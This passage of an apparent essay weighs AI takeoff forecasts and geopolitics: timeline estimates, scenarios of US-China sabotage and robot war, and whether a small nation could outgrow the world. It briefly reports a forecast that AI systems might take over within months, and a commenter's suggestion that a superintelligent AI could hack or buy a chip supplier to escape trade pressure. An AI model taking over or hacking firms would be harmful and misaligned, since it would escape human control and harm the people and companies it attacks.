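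Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this by November had been less than 4%.

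Zvi Mowshowitz responded more cautiously in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), putting the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Mowshowitz warned against plans that need more time than this, and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. The same post reports that Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

These forecasts are about software, but an automated economy also needs robots that can do physical work. If those robots were ready too and the 15% state began its build-out in January 2028, it would reach a third of its rivals' output around May 2030 in the fast case and August 2032 in the slower one. If outsiders needed three years to prepare, in the fast case they would have to start in May 2027, before they could see any build-out.

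### Other dated scenarios

In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, outsiders notice in time and still fail. China takes the lead by building more robots, which lets it produce more computing power. The US sabotages it heavily, China retaliates, and after about a year the conflict becomes a war fought largely by drones and robots. China wins because its industry grows faster. Sabotage helps the weaker side only if it slows the stronger side more, and here a year of it doesn't slow China enough.

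Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a case with much less time to decide. If the US were about to get superintelligence three months before China, China might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. That could also create an opportunity for a deal. Of the five coalitions in the previous section, only the one that intervened in Libya acted within three months. A single government could move faster, but it would have little time to check whether its fears were justified.

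The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China delay it until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they do this through a verified agreement and spread the technology's power widely in the meantime. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Growth this fast needn't end other countries' chance to intervene if their economies grow at the same pace. At that rate, a state that began with 15% of world output and had a head start of less than eleven months would still produce less than a third of its rivals' combined output.

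### Could a small nation outgrow the world?

A commenter on Davidson's essay thought that a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The commenter had also worked on *AI 2027*, so the two claims are not independent.

With a head start of years, a small state could catch up with its rivals. A state with 2% of world output that doubled its output every year would reach a third of its rivals' output after four years and match them after 5.6, if their output stayed constant. With a head start of months, it would have to grow much faster. In the commenter's example, Israel has a six-month lead. It produces about half a percent of world output, so it would have to double its output every 24 days to match everyone else in that time. That rate is within Binder's range for advanced energy production alone, but robots and chips would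 probably take longer to multiply.

But Israel could also grow through trade. The commenter imagined it selling software, drugs and AI services abroad and spending the income on minerals and machinery. Davidson replied that important suppliers might demand a large share of the gains. ASML, for example, could refuse to sell its chip-printing machines and wait six months for the runner-up to make a better offer. The commenter thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or hiring away its staff.

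The condition that nobody blockades the nation therefore matters most when the plan depends on trade. A small state that bought most of its machinery abroad would be highly vulnerable to an embargo during those months. But its customers might be reluctant to stop buying its cheap drugs and excellent software.
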